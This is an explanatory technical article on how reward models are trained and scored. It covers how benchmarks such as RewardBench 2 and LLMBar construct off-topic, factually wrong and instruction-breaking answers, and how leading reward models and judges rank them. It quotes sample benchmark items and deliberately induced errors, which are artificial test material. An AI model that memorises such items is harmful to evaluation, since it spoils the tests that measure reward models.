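# How reward models rank off-topic, factually wrong and instruction-breaking answers against correct ones

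## What does a reward model score, and what counts as an error type?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should reflect how good people would judge the response to be. Developers of language models train reward models on large collections of judgements about which of two responses is better. They then use the scores to choose among candidate answers or to train the language model itself, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score comes without a reason, so a low one may be due to a false claim, an answer to a different question, or just clumsy prose. Researchers therefore need answers with known mistakes to find out which mistakes a reward model catches.

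Suppose a user types, "How long do I boil an egg to get a hard yolk? Answer in one sentence." Here are four responses a language model might give, with invented scores for example calculations.

| Response | Text | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Boil it for ten to twelve minutes, then cool it in cold water. | 3.0 |
| Off-topic | To poach an egg, slide it into barely simmering water and lift it out after about three minutes. | −1.0 |
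| Factual error | Boil it for two minutes, by which time the yolk is firm all the way through. | 1.0 |
| Instruction violation | Boil it for ten to twelve minutes. Then cool it in cold water. The cold water stops the cooking. | 3.5 |

The last score is awkward on purpose: the three-sentence answer beats the correct one.

### From comparisons to a number

Engineers build a standard reward model from an existing language model, as Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They add a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the response into one number. They then train the model on triples of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, where a person or another language model has judged $y_c$ to be better than $y_r$.

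What connects those decisions to a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If the strength is the exponential of a score $s$, the probability that the chosen response wins becomes

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(x,y_c)}}{e^{s(x,y_c)}+e^{s(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

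Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)\big).$$

The correct egg answer scores 3.0 and the one with the wrong boiling time scores 1.0, so the margin, the correct response's score minus the wrong one's, is 2. The exponentials of the scores are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the probability is 20.1/22.8, or about 88%, and the loss is about 0.13. The margin against the poaching recipe is 4, which gives a probability of 98% and a loss of 0.02. The margin against the three-sentence answer is −0.5, which gives a probability of 38% and a loss of 0.97.

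A pair's effect on the scores during training is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives to the correct order, which is the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin. This value is 0.12 for the boiling-time pair and 0.62 for the three-sentence pair. The three-sentence pair, which is in the wrong order, therefore has about five times the effect of the boiling-time pair, which is already in the right order by a margin of 2. The pair with the poaching recipe has almost no effect.

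All of this assumes that the labellers chose the correct answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of the method to language models, describes its reward model as predicting the log odds that a summary is the better one "as judged by our labelers". The score therefore predicts the labellers' preference, even when they are mistaken. If they prefer the two-minute answer for its confident tone and don't know how long eggs take to cook, the same formula raises the wrong answer's score.

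The label also carries little information. Annotators sometimes grade how much better one response is, say on a five-point scale, but Lambert notes that the most common practice is to reduce the grade to chosen and rejected. Meta included the strength of preference in the loss for its language model Llama 2, but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. With only chosen and rejected labels, a poaching recipe and an answer with a single wrong number both enter training as rejected responses, with no record of what was wrong. Any sensitivity to a particular kind of error has to come from which pairs are in the data and from what the underlying language model can already tell apart.

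Developers can also build the pairs from correctness, labeling a right answer as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. Lambert points out that the result is still a Bradley-Terry model. The loss is the same, and only the meaning of the label changes.

### Why only differences within one prompt carry meaning

Add 10 to each of the four egg scores. They become 13, 9, 11 and 13.5, and every margin is what it was. So is every probability, and so is the loss. In general, replace $s(x,y)$ by $s(x,y)+c(x)$, where $c$ may be any function of the prompt alone:

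$$\big(s(x,y_c)+c(x)\big)-\big(s(x,y_r)+c(x)\big)=s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r).$$

A constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt cancels when two of those answers are compared, whatever its size. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. They call this ambiguity a well-known under-specification of this family of models. They also prove that equivalent reward functions lead to the same best policy (the language model in training) under the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model.

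Practitioners sometimes add a constant to a reward model's scores, which the loss permits. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports adding the same bias for all prompts so that answers written by the labellers scored 0 on average. The loss also permits a different constant for each prompt.

A score on its own therefore means very little. Suppose the same reward model gives 0.4 to a correct answer about the capital of Australia and 1.0 to the two-minute egg answer. This doesn't show that it rates the egg answer higher in any useful sense, because no training pair compared the two. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn the strength of preferences, states more generally that preference data determine scores only up to a shift, and that comparisons are meaningful only between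 items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the per-prompt constants in a reward model's scores free, but they may still carry information because the model shares its parameters across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this by subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged. But when they pooled the responses to 378 prompts and kept the top-scoring 30%, the subtraction lowered the average human rating of the kept responses for all six open reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six models had been trained only on pairs, and two of those three had the largest drops. So the constants held some information about quality on that dataset. How much they hold on other datasets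 has to be measured, because the loss doesn't guarantee any.

The constant cancels because the model is trained on pairs. Some reward models are instead trained by regression on numerical ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that adding a constant to every score does change the loss for these models, because the scores have to match the level of the ratings as well as their order. This matters little for the egg question, since all four answers belong to one prompt and adding a constant doesn't change their order.

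### Three kinds of wrong

An off-topic response answers a different prompt from the one the user gave, often fluently. A factual error is a false statement in a response that is otherwise on topic. An instruction violation is a failure to meet an explicit requirement of the prompt, such as a length limit or a ban on a certain letter. These categories roughly match the Focus, Factuality and Precise Instruction Following parts of *RewardBench 2*, a test set for reward models (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

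Each wrong egg answer has, as far as possible, only one type of error. The poaching recipe is true and keeps to the one-sentence limit, but it is off-topic. The two-minute answer addresses the question in one sentence but is false. The three-sentence answer is true and addresses the question but breaks the length limit. Real test items can be similar. For a question about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one rejected response in the set from Malik and colleagues discusses the long-term environmental effects of the bombings. Such a response could be entirely accurate and still not answer the question.

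These error types can overlap. A fifth response, "Boil it for six minutes", is false if it refers to hard yolks, but good advice and off-topic if it refers to soft-boiled eggs. A strict reader could also call it an instruction violation because it ignores the requirement for a hard yolk. The text doesn't specify the yolk, so it fits all three readings. Answering the question is arguably the first instruction in any prompt, and the InstructGPT labelling form had a single yes-or-no item for responses that fail to follow "the correct instruction / task", which would cover the poaching recipe and quite possibly the three-sentence response too. Keeping the types separate is still useful because they need different checks. A program can count sentences, but judging a boiling time takes knowledge of eggs, and spotting the poaching recipe mostly takes rereading the prompt carefully.

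An answer can also contain several types of error. If a prompt asks for a two-sentence guide to boiling an egg, a three-sentence guide to poaching one for half an hour would be off-topic, factually wrong and too long. A low score for that answer wouldn't show which error lowered it. Measuring the effect of each error type separately requires wrong answers with only one error each, which are hard to produce.

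### What "correct" has to mean

Neither the two-minute answer nor the three-sentence answer is better than the other until someone states the criterion for comparing them. Most cooks would prefer the three-sentence answer, because two minutes leaves the yolk runny. Someone whose software shows only the first sentence of a response wouldn't notice that this answer broke the one-sentence limit. A script that rejects anything longer than one sentence would accept only the two-minute answer.

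Malik and colleagues met this problem when they built their instruction-following items. A response to such an item should be good and also satisfy a constraint, and they write that it is not clear in advance whether a poor response that meets the constraint beats a good one that misses it. They avoided this question by keeping quality roughly equal within each item, so that the constraint determines which response is correct. The label "correct" therefore means "meets the constraint, other things being about equal" and is not a judgment of the whole response.

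Human preference labels have a different weakness, which is that people disagree. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the ceiling on accuracy for older preference test sets at 60 to 70% because of this disagreement. Their own test set, RewardBench, instead used pairs in which one answer is worse for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in a program or an incorrect fact. A reward model that fails on one of these pairs has made a mistake, whereas a failure on an older pair may only mean that its ranking matches that of the annotators who preferred the other answer.

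For the egg prompt, a usable criterion would be that the response gives a time for hard-boiling an egg, that the time is correct, and that the response is one sentence long. More than one response can meet this criterion. "About eleven minutes." is as correct as the answer in the table, so a gap between their scores would not be evidence about errors.

### Counting the mistakes

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. Random scoring gets 50% on average. Best-of-4 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the one correct response outscores all three wrong ones, and random scoring gets 25% on average. With the invented numbers, the reward model orders two of the three egg pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy on this prompt is 67%. It fails the prompt on best-of-4 because the three-sentence answer scored highest. The order among the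 wrong answers doesn't affect either figure.

Pairwise accuracy and best-of-4 accuracy are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. If a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly, with three pairs for each prompt, its best-of-4 accuracy can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 90% if the misranked pairs come in threes, all from the same prompt, and 70% if each belongs to a different prompt. A score of 70% is therefore much more respectable on sets of four than on pairs, where it is mediocre.

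The margin measures how much the correct answer won or lost by, which neither accuracy records. For random scores it averages zero. Within one reward model and one prompt, it translates into a probability, as above, but margins from different reward models aren't directly comparable. A margin of 2 may be large for one model and small for another. Malik and colleagues note that reward models may have widely different score ranges, so they convert scores to ranks before comparing models.

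Generative judges are language models prompted to compare or rate responses. They write their verdict as words or digits, whereas a classifier reward model outputs a score from an added layer. When generative judges rate each response separately from 1 to 10, they often give several responses the same rating. Malik and colleagues therefore award half a point when the correct response ties with one other for first place, and a quarter of a point when all four tie.

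## How are answers with a known error made for a test?

A test item for a reward model needs a prompt, a correct response, one or more wrong responses, and some reason to trust the labels. For the wrong responses, test builders either collect mistakes that language models make when asked to answer well (natural errors) or tell a model or a person to make mistakes on purpose (induced errors). Natural errors are closer to what a reward model scores in use, but someone has to find them. Induced errors can be labeled as wrong from the start, but a model told to make a mistake doesn't always make one.

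Take the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" and this correct response:

> The starch in the crumb slowly recrystallises after baking, which makes it firm. This happens fastest at fridge temperature.

There are four common ways to get a wrong answer to go with it.

### Sampling answers and sorting them

The simplest method is to give several language models the prompt many times and sort the responses into right and wrong. One of them will probably eventually write something like "Bread dries out after baking, which makes it hard. Keep it in the fridge to slow this down." This is a natural error that many people also make. Bread goes firm even in a sealed bag, and the fridge speeds this up.

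The hard part is sorting correct responses from incorrect ones. The benchmark's builder can run tests on a program or compare a numerical answer with an answer key. In the first RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues included 447 maths pairs, each with a reference answer and an incorrect answer from a language model. People wrote the reference answers, so a reward model could get these pairs right by detecting human writing rather than checking the maths.

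Without an answer key, a builder can treat the models' most common final answer as correct. For the Math part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found that answer by sampling five responses from each of several models. A small language model then graded each response against it. They also checked all 183 items by hand, because even the best models are unreliable graders of maths. This method wouldn't help with the bread question, which has no short final answer to count. If drying out is the popular explanation, the method would also select the wrong answer.

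Natural errors also become scarce as models improve. Most recent models handled the harmful prompts in the Safety part of RewardBench 2 correctly, so Malik and colleagues had to add weaker and deliberately unsafe models, and trick others with special prompts, to get enough bad responses.

### Telling a model to be wrong

A builder who can't find enough mistakes can order them. For some of the factual items in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that told the model to make subtle factual errors. In the bread answer, one changed word is enough:

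> The starch in the crumb slowly recrystallises after baking, which makes it firm. This happens slowest at fridge temperature.

If changing one word in a correct answer lowers its score, that word must be the cause. But a model whose system prompt asks for an error usually writes a whole new response, which can also differ from the correct one in length, structure and tone. RM-Bench, another test set for reward models, comes closer to a one-word change in its chat items by inserting errors into an existing good response.

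It is hard to get a model to make subtle mistakes on request. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* while building LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that tests whether a judge can tell which response follows the instruction. They asked GPT-4 for responses that looked correct but were unhelpful, and most of the responses were either correct or obviously bad. When the prompt asked why 4/16 equals 1/4, GPT-4 wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. The researchers kept only 47 pairs, which form the GPTOut set.

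Some of the remaining pairs are debatable. In one, where the instruction is to make up a nickname, the rejected response offers "Nickname" and the chosen response asks the user for an interesting fact about themselves. A user could fairly complain that neither contains a usable nickname. Zeng and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage when it judges this set, because it wrote the wrong answers.

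### Answering a different question

An off-topic response needs no deliberate mistake. The builder changes the question and asks a model to answer the new one as well as it can. "Why does bread go stale?" might become "Why does bread go mouldy?", with this answer:

> Spores from the air land on the crumb and grow in its moisture, which makes it furry. They grow more slowly at fridge temperature.

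Everything in this response is true, but it doesn't explain why a loaf goes hard. The builder pairs it with the original question and labels it rejected.

RewardBench 2 takes this method from LLMBar, which has two versions of it. In the Neighbor set (134 pairs), the new question already exists. Zeng and colleagues took an instruction $I$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and looked for the most similar other instruction whose similarity stayed below a threshold $\epsilon$:

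$$I' = \underset{I'' \in \mathcal{D},\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'').$$

The similarity comes from a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. If the threshold is 0.9 and three candidates have similarities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40, the formula discards the first as too close to the original and picks the second. Without the threshold, the method would often pick a paraphrase of the original, so the "off-topic" answer would be correct.

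In Neighbor, the rejected response also comes from a stronger source than the chosen one. A weak model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, answered the original instruction, while a better OpenAI model or a human writer, depending on the dataset, wrote the rejected response. In one pair, the original instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with side 4, and the neighbouring one is to explain how to calculate a cube's surface area in general. LLaMA answered 144. Zeng and colleagues corrected this by hand to 96, so the chosen response is a bare number and the rejected one is a polished explanation of the formula. Besides being off-topic, the explanation contains an error if taken literally, because its first step is to multiply the side "by itself twice", which gives the volume.

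For the GPTInst set (92 pairs), GPT-4 wrote the new question and ChatGPT answered it. GPT-4 was told to write a question whose correct answer would look like a correct answer to the original question but would not be. It changed a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" into one about "bigger fish to fry", which works well. But it also changed "Why do we feel remorse when we perceive our actions as being immoral?" into a question about feeling guilt over unethical behaviour. A good answer to that question would also be a good answer to the original.

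Zeng and colleagues wrote the 46 pairs of the Manual set themselves. In one pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The chosen response says in five words that there was an independence referendum. The rejected response is a long paragraph about the region and its independence movement that never mentions the vote.

Neighbor, GPTInst, GPTOut and Manual make up LLMBar's adversarial part, and all four went through two filters. In the first, four ChatGPT-based judges evaluated each pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts per pair. Zeng and colleagues dropped a pair if most verdicts were right. They then read the remaining pairs and repaired or discarded the doubtful ones. The first filter makes the adversarial part hard by design, so a judge's accuracy on it is a poor guide to how often that judge would misjudge ordinary responses.

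The remaining 100 pairs, the Natural set, come from existing preference data. Zeng and colleagues removed pairs where the label was a matter of taste, such as a choice between "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" as an example of a yes-or-no question. They rewrote others until one response was clearly better. They then had two co-authors who hadn't worked on the labels judge each of 80 pairs from across LLMBar. The two agreed on 75 of the 80 pairs, or 94%, compared with 63% and 66% for two earlier sets of ordinary preferences.

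### Adding a rule that a program can check

Add "Do not use commas" to the bread question. The correct response from the start of this section has a comma after "baking", so it is now an instruction violation. A response that follows the rule would be:

> The starch in the crumb slowly recrystallises after baking and this makes it firm. This happens fastest at fridge temperature.

When an instruction is verifiable, a short program can label whether a response follows it, whatever the topic. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of prompts with such instructions. It was designed to test the language models that write responses, but the same checks can label responses for a reward model.

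Such a program checks only whether an answer follows the rule, so it would pass the answer about mould if someone took out the comma. It can also be too strict. For example, a search for a required closing line may fail a response that has the line in bold, because of the extra formatting characters.

### RewardBench 2 from prompt to label

RewardBench 2 uses all of these methods in one test set. About 70% of its prompts are questions people asked AI systems in real use. These come mostly from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of chat logs gathered with the users' consent. Malik and colleagues chose unpublished prompts to keep the test set independent of the benchmarks for finished language models, because shared prompts would make a correlation between the two sets of scores less convincing. They sorted the prompts by quality and topic with classifiers and by hand, and checked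 for overlap with twenty common benchmarks. About 3,000 prompts passed the first selection and 1,865 made the final set, including 475 in Factuality, 160 in Precise Instruction Following, and 495 in Focus, the off-topic part. Each prompt in these three parts has one correct and three wrong responses.

Scores based on fewer items are less precise. If a reward model gets 40% of items right, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 160 items and about 4 with 495. Small differences between reward models on Precise Instruction Following could therefore easily be due to chance.

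**Factuality.** The responses come from nine language models, some answering normally and some with the system prompt that asks for subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled each response accurate or inaccurate, and Malik and colleagues combined one accurate response with three inaccurate ones. They asked a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which of the four was most accurate. Malik and colleagues dropped items on which the two models disagreed, which removed about 30%, and spot-checked examples. They report a final mix of 213 natural and 269 induced, which is seven more than the 475 items in the set.

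Claude's agreement confirms that the chosen response is the best of the four, but not that each rejected response contains an error. If GPT-4o mistakenly marks an accurate response as inaccurate, Claude sees two accurate responses, and a random pick between them keeps the item half the time. GPT-4o was also one of the nine writers, so it graded some of its own work. The dropped 30% probably includes many of the subtlest errors, since two judges are most likely to disagree on those.

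**Precise Instruction Following.** Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each prompt, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The constraints come from IFBench, a newer benchmark of checkable instructions. They removed nonsensical combinations, such as a rule about variable names on a question unrelated to code. They then used verifier functions, small programs like the comma check, to find one response that met the constraint and three that didn't.

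All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, which keeps their general quality roughly equal. If a strong model had written the response that meets the constraint and a weak model the other three, a reward model could pick the correct one by general quality and ignore the constraint. If the weak model had written the correct response and the strong model the others, it would be unclear which response should win.

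The answer that follows a rule and the one that breaks it aren't exactly equal in other respects, because following a rule can make an answer worse. One discarded rule required each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, which would ruin almost any sensible explanation. Malik and colleagues removed the strictest word-level rules for this reason, and read every remaining item to make sure the rule hadn't damaged the chosen response.

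For **Focus**, a language model slightly changed each human prompt, and the answers to the changed prompts became the three rejected responses. For the atomic bomb question, these cover post-war international relations, American public opinion and the environmental effects. All three mention Hiroshima, Nagasaki and 1945 in their opening sentence, so matching keywords wouldn't show that they are off-topic. Malik and colleagues checked by hand that the method works, but they didn't check every item. Zeng and colleagues, who did check every item in their own test, warn that an answer to a similar instruction can also be correct for the original. Some of the rejected responses in Focus are therefore probably correct.

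### How many labels are wrong

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in RewardBench 2, which Land co-authored, and six other benchmarks. They collected answers from 114 models and flagged the items on which more capable models were more likely to give answers that differed from the label. When a hard item is labeled correctly, more capable models are usually more likely to match the label.

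They flagged 37 of 380 Factuality items (10%), 42 of 406 Focus items (10%) and 23 of 112 Precise Instruction Following items (21%). A flagged item needs another check but isn't necessarily wrong. GPT-5.4 reviewed the flagged items from all seven benchmarks and judged 81% of them to be mislabelled or a matter of taste.

The 21% is surprising because a program made those labels, and programs count commas reliably. Land and Bikel blame rules of this kind for cases where the chosen response follows a constraint literally but a rejected one serves the user better. Another possible explanation is that language models are often bad at counting letters and words, so capable ones may agree on the response that reads best and overlook the broken rule. The flag would then indicate the models' mistake rather than a wrong label. If all 23 labels really are wrong, a perfect reward model would score only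 about 79% on that set of items.

Reading every item by hand doesn't remove all doubt about the labels either. Land and Bikel also flagged 10% of the Chat Hard section of the first RewardBench, where 419 of the 456 pairs come from LLMBar. The other 37 have ordinary preference labels, so the flagged share of the LLMBar pairs may be lower.

### What else differs between right and wrong answers

Even with a correct label, a reward model can get an item right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the error, such as which language model wrote the answer. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models rank responses from eight language models to the same 977 prompts. Reward models ranked the output of the language model they were built on, or of its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. A wrong answer from a related model may therefore score slightly higher. For Factuality,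 they tried taking all four responses from one language model and also mixing models at random. They chose the mix because neither version was clearly harder and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. That correlation suggests the choice has little effect on which reward models score highest, but it doesn't rule out an effect on single items.

Length and tone are harder to hold constant. LLMBar's adversarial part often deliberately gives the wrong answer the more appealing length and tone, as in the pair with the five words about Catalonia. A reward model that scores short answers higher would rank that pair correctly on length alone. A constraint can also change the style directly. For example, adding an emoji after every sentence changes a response's tone, and a reward model may score responses with emojis higher or lower regardless of what the prompt asks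 for.

None of these methods controls how large the error is. In one rejected response to a Factuality question about how Test cricket differs from the one-day game, each Test team plays at least four innings, when the limit is two. Another rejected response includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Each counts as one factual error, although the second should be much easier to spot. Off-topic answers also vary in how far they stray, because the question they answer may be closely related to the original or share only a few words with it.

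| Method | Error type | Label source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample many answers and sort them | Natural errors, mostly factual or mathematical | Tests, answer key, majority vote or judge models | A mistake shared by the voters or judges becomes the "correct" answer |
| Tell a model to make subtle errors | Factual error | The request itself, confirmed by judge models or people | The model may answer correctly or make an obvious mistake |
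| Answer a neighbouring or rewritten prompt | Off-topic response | The change of prompt; in LLMBar, also a check of every item | The answer may still fit the original prompt |
| Add a constraint | Instruction violation | A program that checks the constraint | The response that passes may be worse in other ways |

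## Which kinds of error are most often scored above the correct answer?

On RewardBench 2, answers that break an instruction outscore the correct answer most often, factually wrong answers less often, and off-topic answers rarely. Malik and colleagues list 21 leading reward models and generative judges, all of which score higher on Focus than on Factuality, and higher on Factuality than on Precise Instruction Following. The highest score on Precise Instruction Following, 66.3%, is below the lowest on Factuality, 67.4%.

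That result is very consistent, but it doesn't establish which errors are hardest for reward models, because each part of the test set has its own prompts and its own way of producing wrong answers. A test set built differently gives a different order of difficulty.

### Scores on RewardBench 2

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier reward model with 8 billion parameters, has the highest average on that list, 84.1%. It also scores highest of the three classifiers in a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM*, which proposes a new kind of judge. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives separate scores for this model and several judges on five of the test set's six parts. Three of its rows use GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, with or without a list of written criteria.

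In the table, rows marked 2026 come from Sun and colleagues, and rows marked 2025 come from Malik and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| System | Figures from | Focus | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (classifier) | 2026 | 98.4 | 84.5 | 64.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (judge) | 2026 | 89.3 | 76.6 | 67.5 | 85.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with criteria it writes itself | 2026 | 80.4 | 73.2 | 70.2 | 85.4 |
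| GPT-OSS-120B with learned criteria | 2026 | 87.5 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B (judge) | 2026 | 84.4 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 72.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (classifier) | 2025 | 98.4 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (judge) | 2025 | 96.8 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 2025 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 2025 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 |
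| QRM-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 2025 | 95.4 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are models from 2025, so their rows are no guide to how newer judges would do.

The Skywork model scored 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following, which means it gave the compliant answer the highest score on about 106 of 160 prompts. On the other 54 or so, at least one answer that breaks the instruction tied with the compliant answer or beat it. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. One of the three rejected responses gives the same Greek derivation as the chosen response but puts all its emojis at the very end. A reward model fails this prompt if it scores any of the three rejected responses above the chosen one. Of the 21 systems on the 2025 list, 14 fail on more than half of the prompts in this part.

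Math's rank among the four parts varies by model. The Skywork model's Math score falls between its scores for Factuality and Precise Instruction Following. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores highest on Math, failing on 10% of the Math prompts and 20% of the off-topic ones.

The learned criteria are the only entry in the table that departs from the usual order. Sun and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B compare the chosen and rejected responses in about 36,600 preference pairs and write criteria that tell them apart. Training then gave each criterion a weight. For a new prompt, a small network picks the six most relevant criteria, and the judge checks the responses against each. This raised the score on Precise Instruction Following from 67.5% to 81.9%, slightly above the 80.6% on Factuality. When the judge wrote its own criteria for each prompt, the score rose only to 70.2%, a difference that could easily be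 chance.

Criteria don't help with every type of error. With self-written criteria, the Focus score fell from 89.3% to 80.4%. Sun and colleagues describe a related failure of the learned criteria on another test set, where a user asks for help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school and the criteria favour four bullet points of advice over the polished text. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a criterion for whether the response did the task.

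The usual order also disappears in very small reward models. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), which proposes a new training method, also reports results for a standard reward model built on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. This reward model scores 37.5% on Factuality, 28.1% on Precise Instruction Following and 16.4% on Focus. Random scoring would get 25%, so the model ranks an off-topic answer first more often than chance would. A standard reward model built on the 1.7-billion-parameter version scores between 23% and 31% on all three. So only reward models that are already fairly good can easily tell off-topic answers from correct ones.

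### What the scores imply for single pairs

A best-of-4 accuracy doesn't show how many pairs a model got wrong, but it does limit the number.

Suppose there are $N$ prompts and the best-of-4 accuracy is $A$. The model fails on $(1-A)N$ prompts. Each failure involves at least one misranked pair and at most three, and a success involves none. The number of misranked pairs is therefore between $(1-A)N$ and $3(1-A)N$. Dividing by the total of $3N$ pairs gives the share of misranked pairs, which is one minus the pairwise accuracy $p$:

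$$\frac{1-A}{3} \le 1-p \le 1-A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A \le p \le 1-\frac{1-A}{3}.$$

The Skywork model's 66.3% on best-of-4 is consistent with a pairwise accuracy between 66.3% and 88.8%. The upper limit, $1-0.337/3$, applies if only one wrong answer outscores the correct one in each failure, and the lower limit applies if all three do. A model that detects the broken instruction on 55% of prompts and ranks the answers at random on the rest would fall in between, with about 66% on best-of-4 and 78% on pairs.

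These limits still hold when there are ties, provided that a tied pair counts as half right and a prompt with a tie for first place gets the fractional credit that Malik and colleagues give. Ties make up only about 2% of the rows in the item-level results that a Stanford site hosts for Malik and colleagues' test set. Both judges and reward models with numerical scores seem to produce them, since QRM-Gemma-2-27B's 37.2% on Precise Instruction Following corresponds to 59.5 points out of 160.

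Each score also has a sampling error, with a usual 95% margin of $1.96\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$ for $n$ prompts.

| Part | Prompts | Skywork model's best-of-4 accuracy | 95% margin (points) | Possible pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 98.4% | ±1.1 | 98.4–99.5% |
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6% | ±3.2 | 84.6–94.9% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 66.3% | ±7.3 | 66.3–88.8% |

The last column gives only the limits from the formula and leaves out sampling error. On these prompts, the Skywork model must have misranked a larger share of the pairs in Factuality than in Focus, since the two ranges don't overlap. The ranges for Factuality and Precise Instruction Following overlap between 84.6% and 88.8%, so it is possible, though not very likely, that the model did equally well on single pairs in both parts and that its failures on Precise Instruction Following were just spread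 over more prompts.

The Skywork model's best-of-4 accuracy differs between Focus, Factuality and Precise Instruction Following by much more than the sampling error. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between Focus and Factuality is 5.0 points with a margin of error of 5.2, so off-topic answers may be no easier for it than factual errors. Its gap between Factuality and Precise Instruction Following is larger than the margin of error, at 13.6 points compared with 8.5.

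Repeating a test on the same prompts can also change the score. Sun and colleagues got 64.1% on Precise Instruction Following with the Skywork model, while Malik and colleagues got 66.3%, a difference of about three and a half prompts.

The limits also affect how to read the 2026 rows, because Sun and colleagues call all their figures pairwise accuracy. The Skywork row is almost certainly best-of-4 accuracy, since it is within 0.1 points of the 2025 row on three of the four parts. The RM-R1 row probably is too, because 29.5% would be far below the 50% expected by chance on pairs. The GPT-OSS-120B rows are harder to classify. If the 81.9% for the learned criteria is pairwise accuracy, the best-of-4 accuracy could be anywhere from 46% to 82%, and the apparent lead over the Skywork model might not exist.

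### How the test set affects the order

An off-topic answer in Focus usually differs from the correct one in almost every sentence. A factually wrong answer may differ in one clause, and an answer that breaks an instruction may lack only a few emojis. This is partly due to the error types themselves, but test builders also choose how subtle the errors are. For example, if a question asks why bread goes stale, an answer about cake would be off-topic but quite hard to spot. Almost any reward model should catch the instruction violation when a prompt asks for French and the answer is in English.

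All the wrong answers in Precise Instruction Following are natural errors, whereas Factuality also includes induced ones. When Malik and colleagues compared versions of Factuality, the one with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models, so this difference may explain some of the gap between the two parts. Dropping the items on which the judge models disagreed probably also made Factuality easier, whereas subtle violations could stay in the instruction items.

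Wrong labels may also lower the score on Precise Instruction Following, since Land and Bikel flagged 21% of the items they analysed there, against 10% in each of the other two parts. But wrong labels probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if those shares held for all the items, every flagged label were wrong and the Skywork model failed on every flagged item, its accuracy on the remaining items would still be lower for Precise Instruction Following (about 83%) than for Factuality (about 94%).

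Land and Bikel flagged the labels of 42 of the 406 Focus items they analysed, but the Skywork model failed on only about 8 of all 495, so it must have picked the labelled answer on at least 34 of the flagged items. Most of those labels may be right. If they aren't, the model often picks the labelled answer for some reason other than its topic, and its 98.4% score would overstate how well it detects off-topic answers.

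### A test with natural errors throughout

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a test set that Frick and colleagues published in 2024, allows a partial check. Its correctness part uses the same basic method for instruction following, knowledge, maths and programming. It has 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks and, for each prompt, 32 responses from language models, with labels based on verifiable answers. The wrong responses in every subject are therefore mistakes that models made when answering the prompts.

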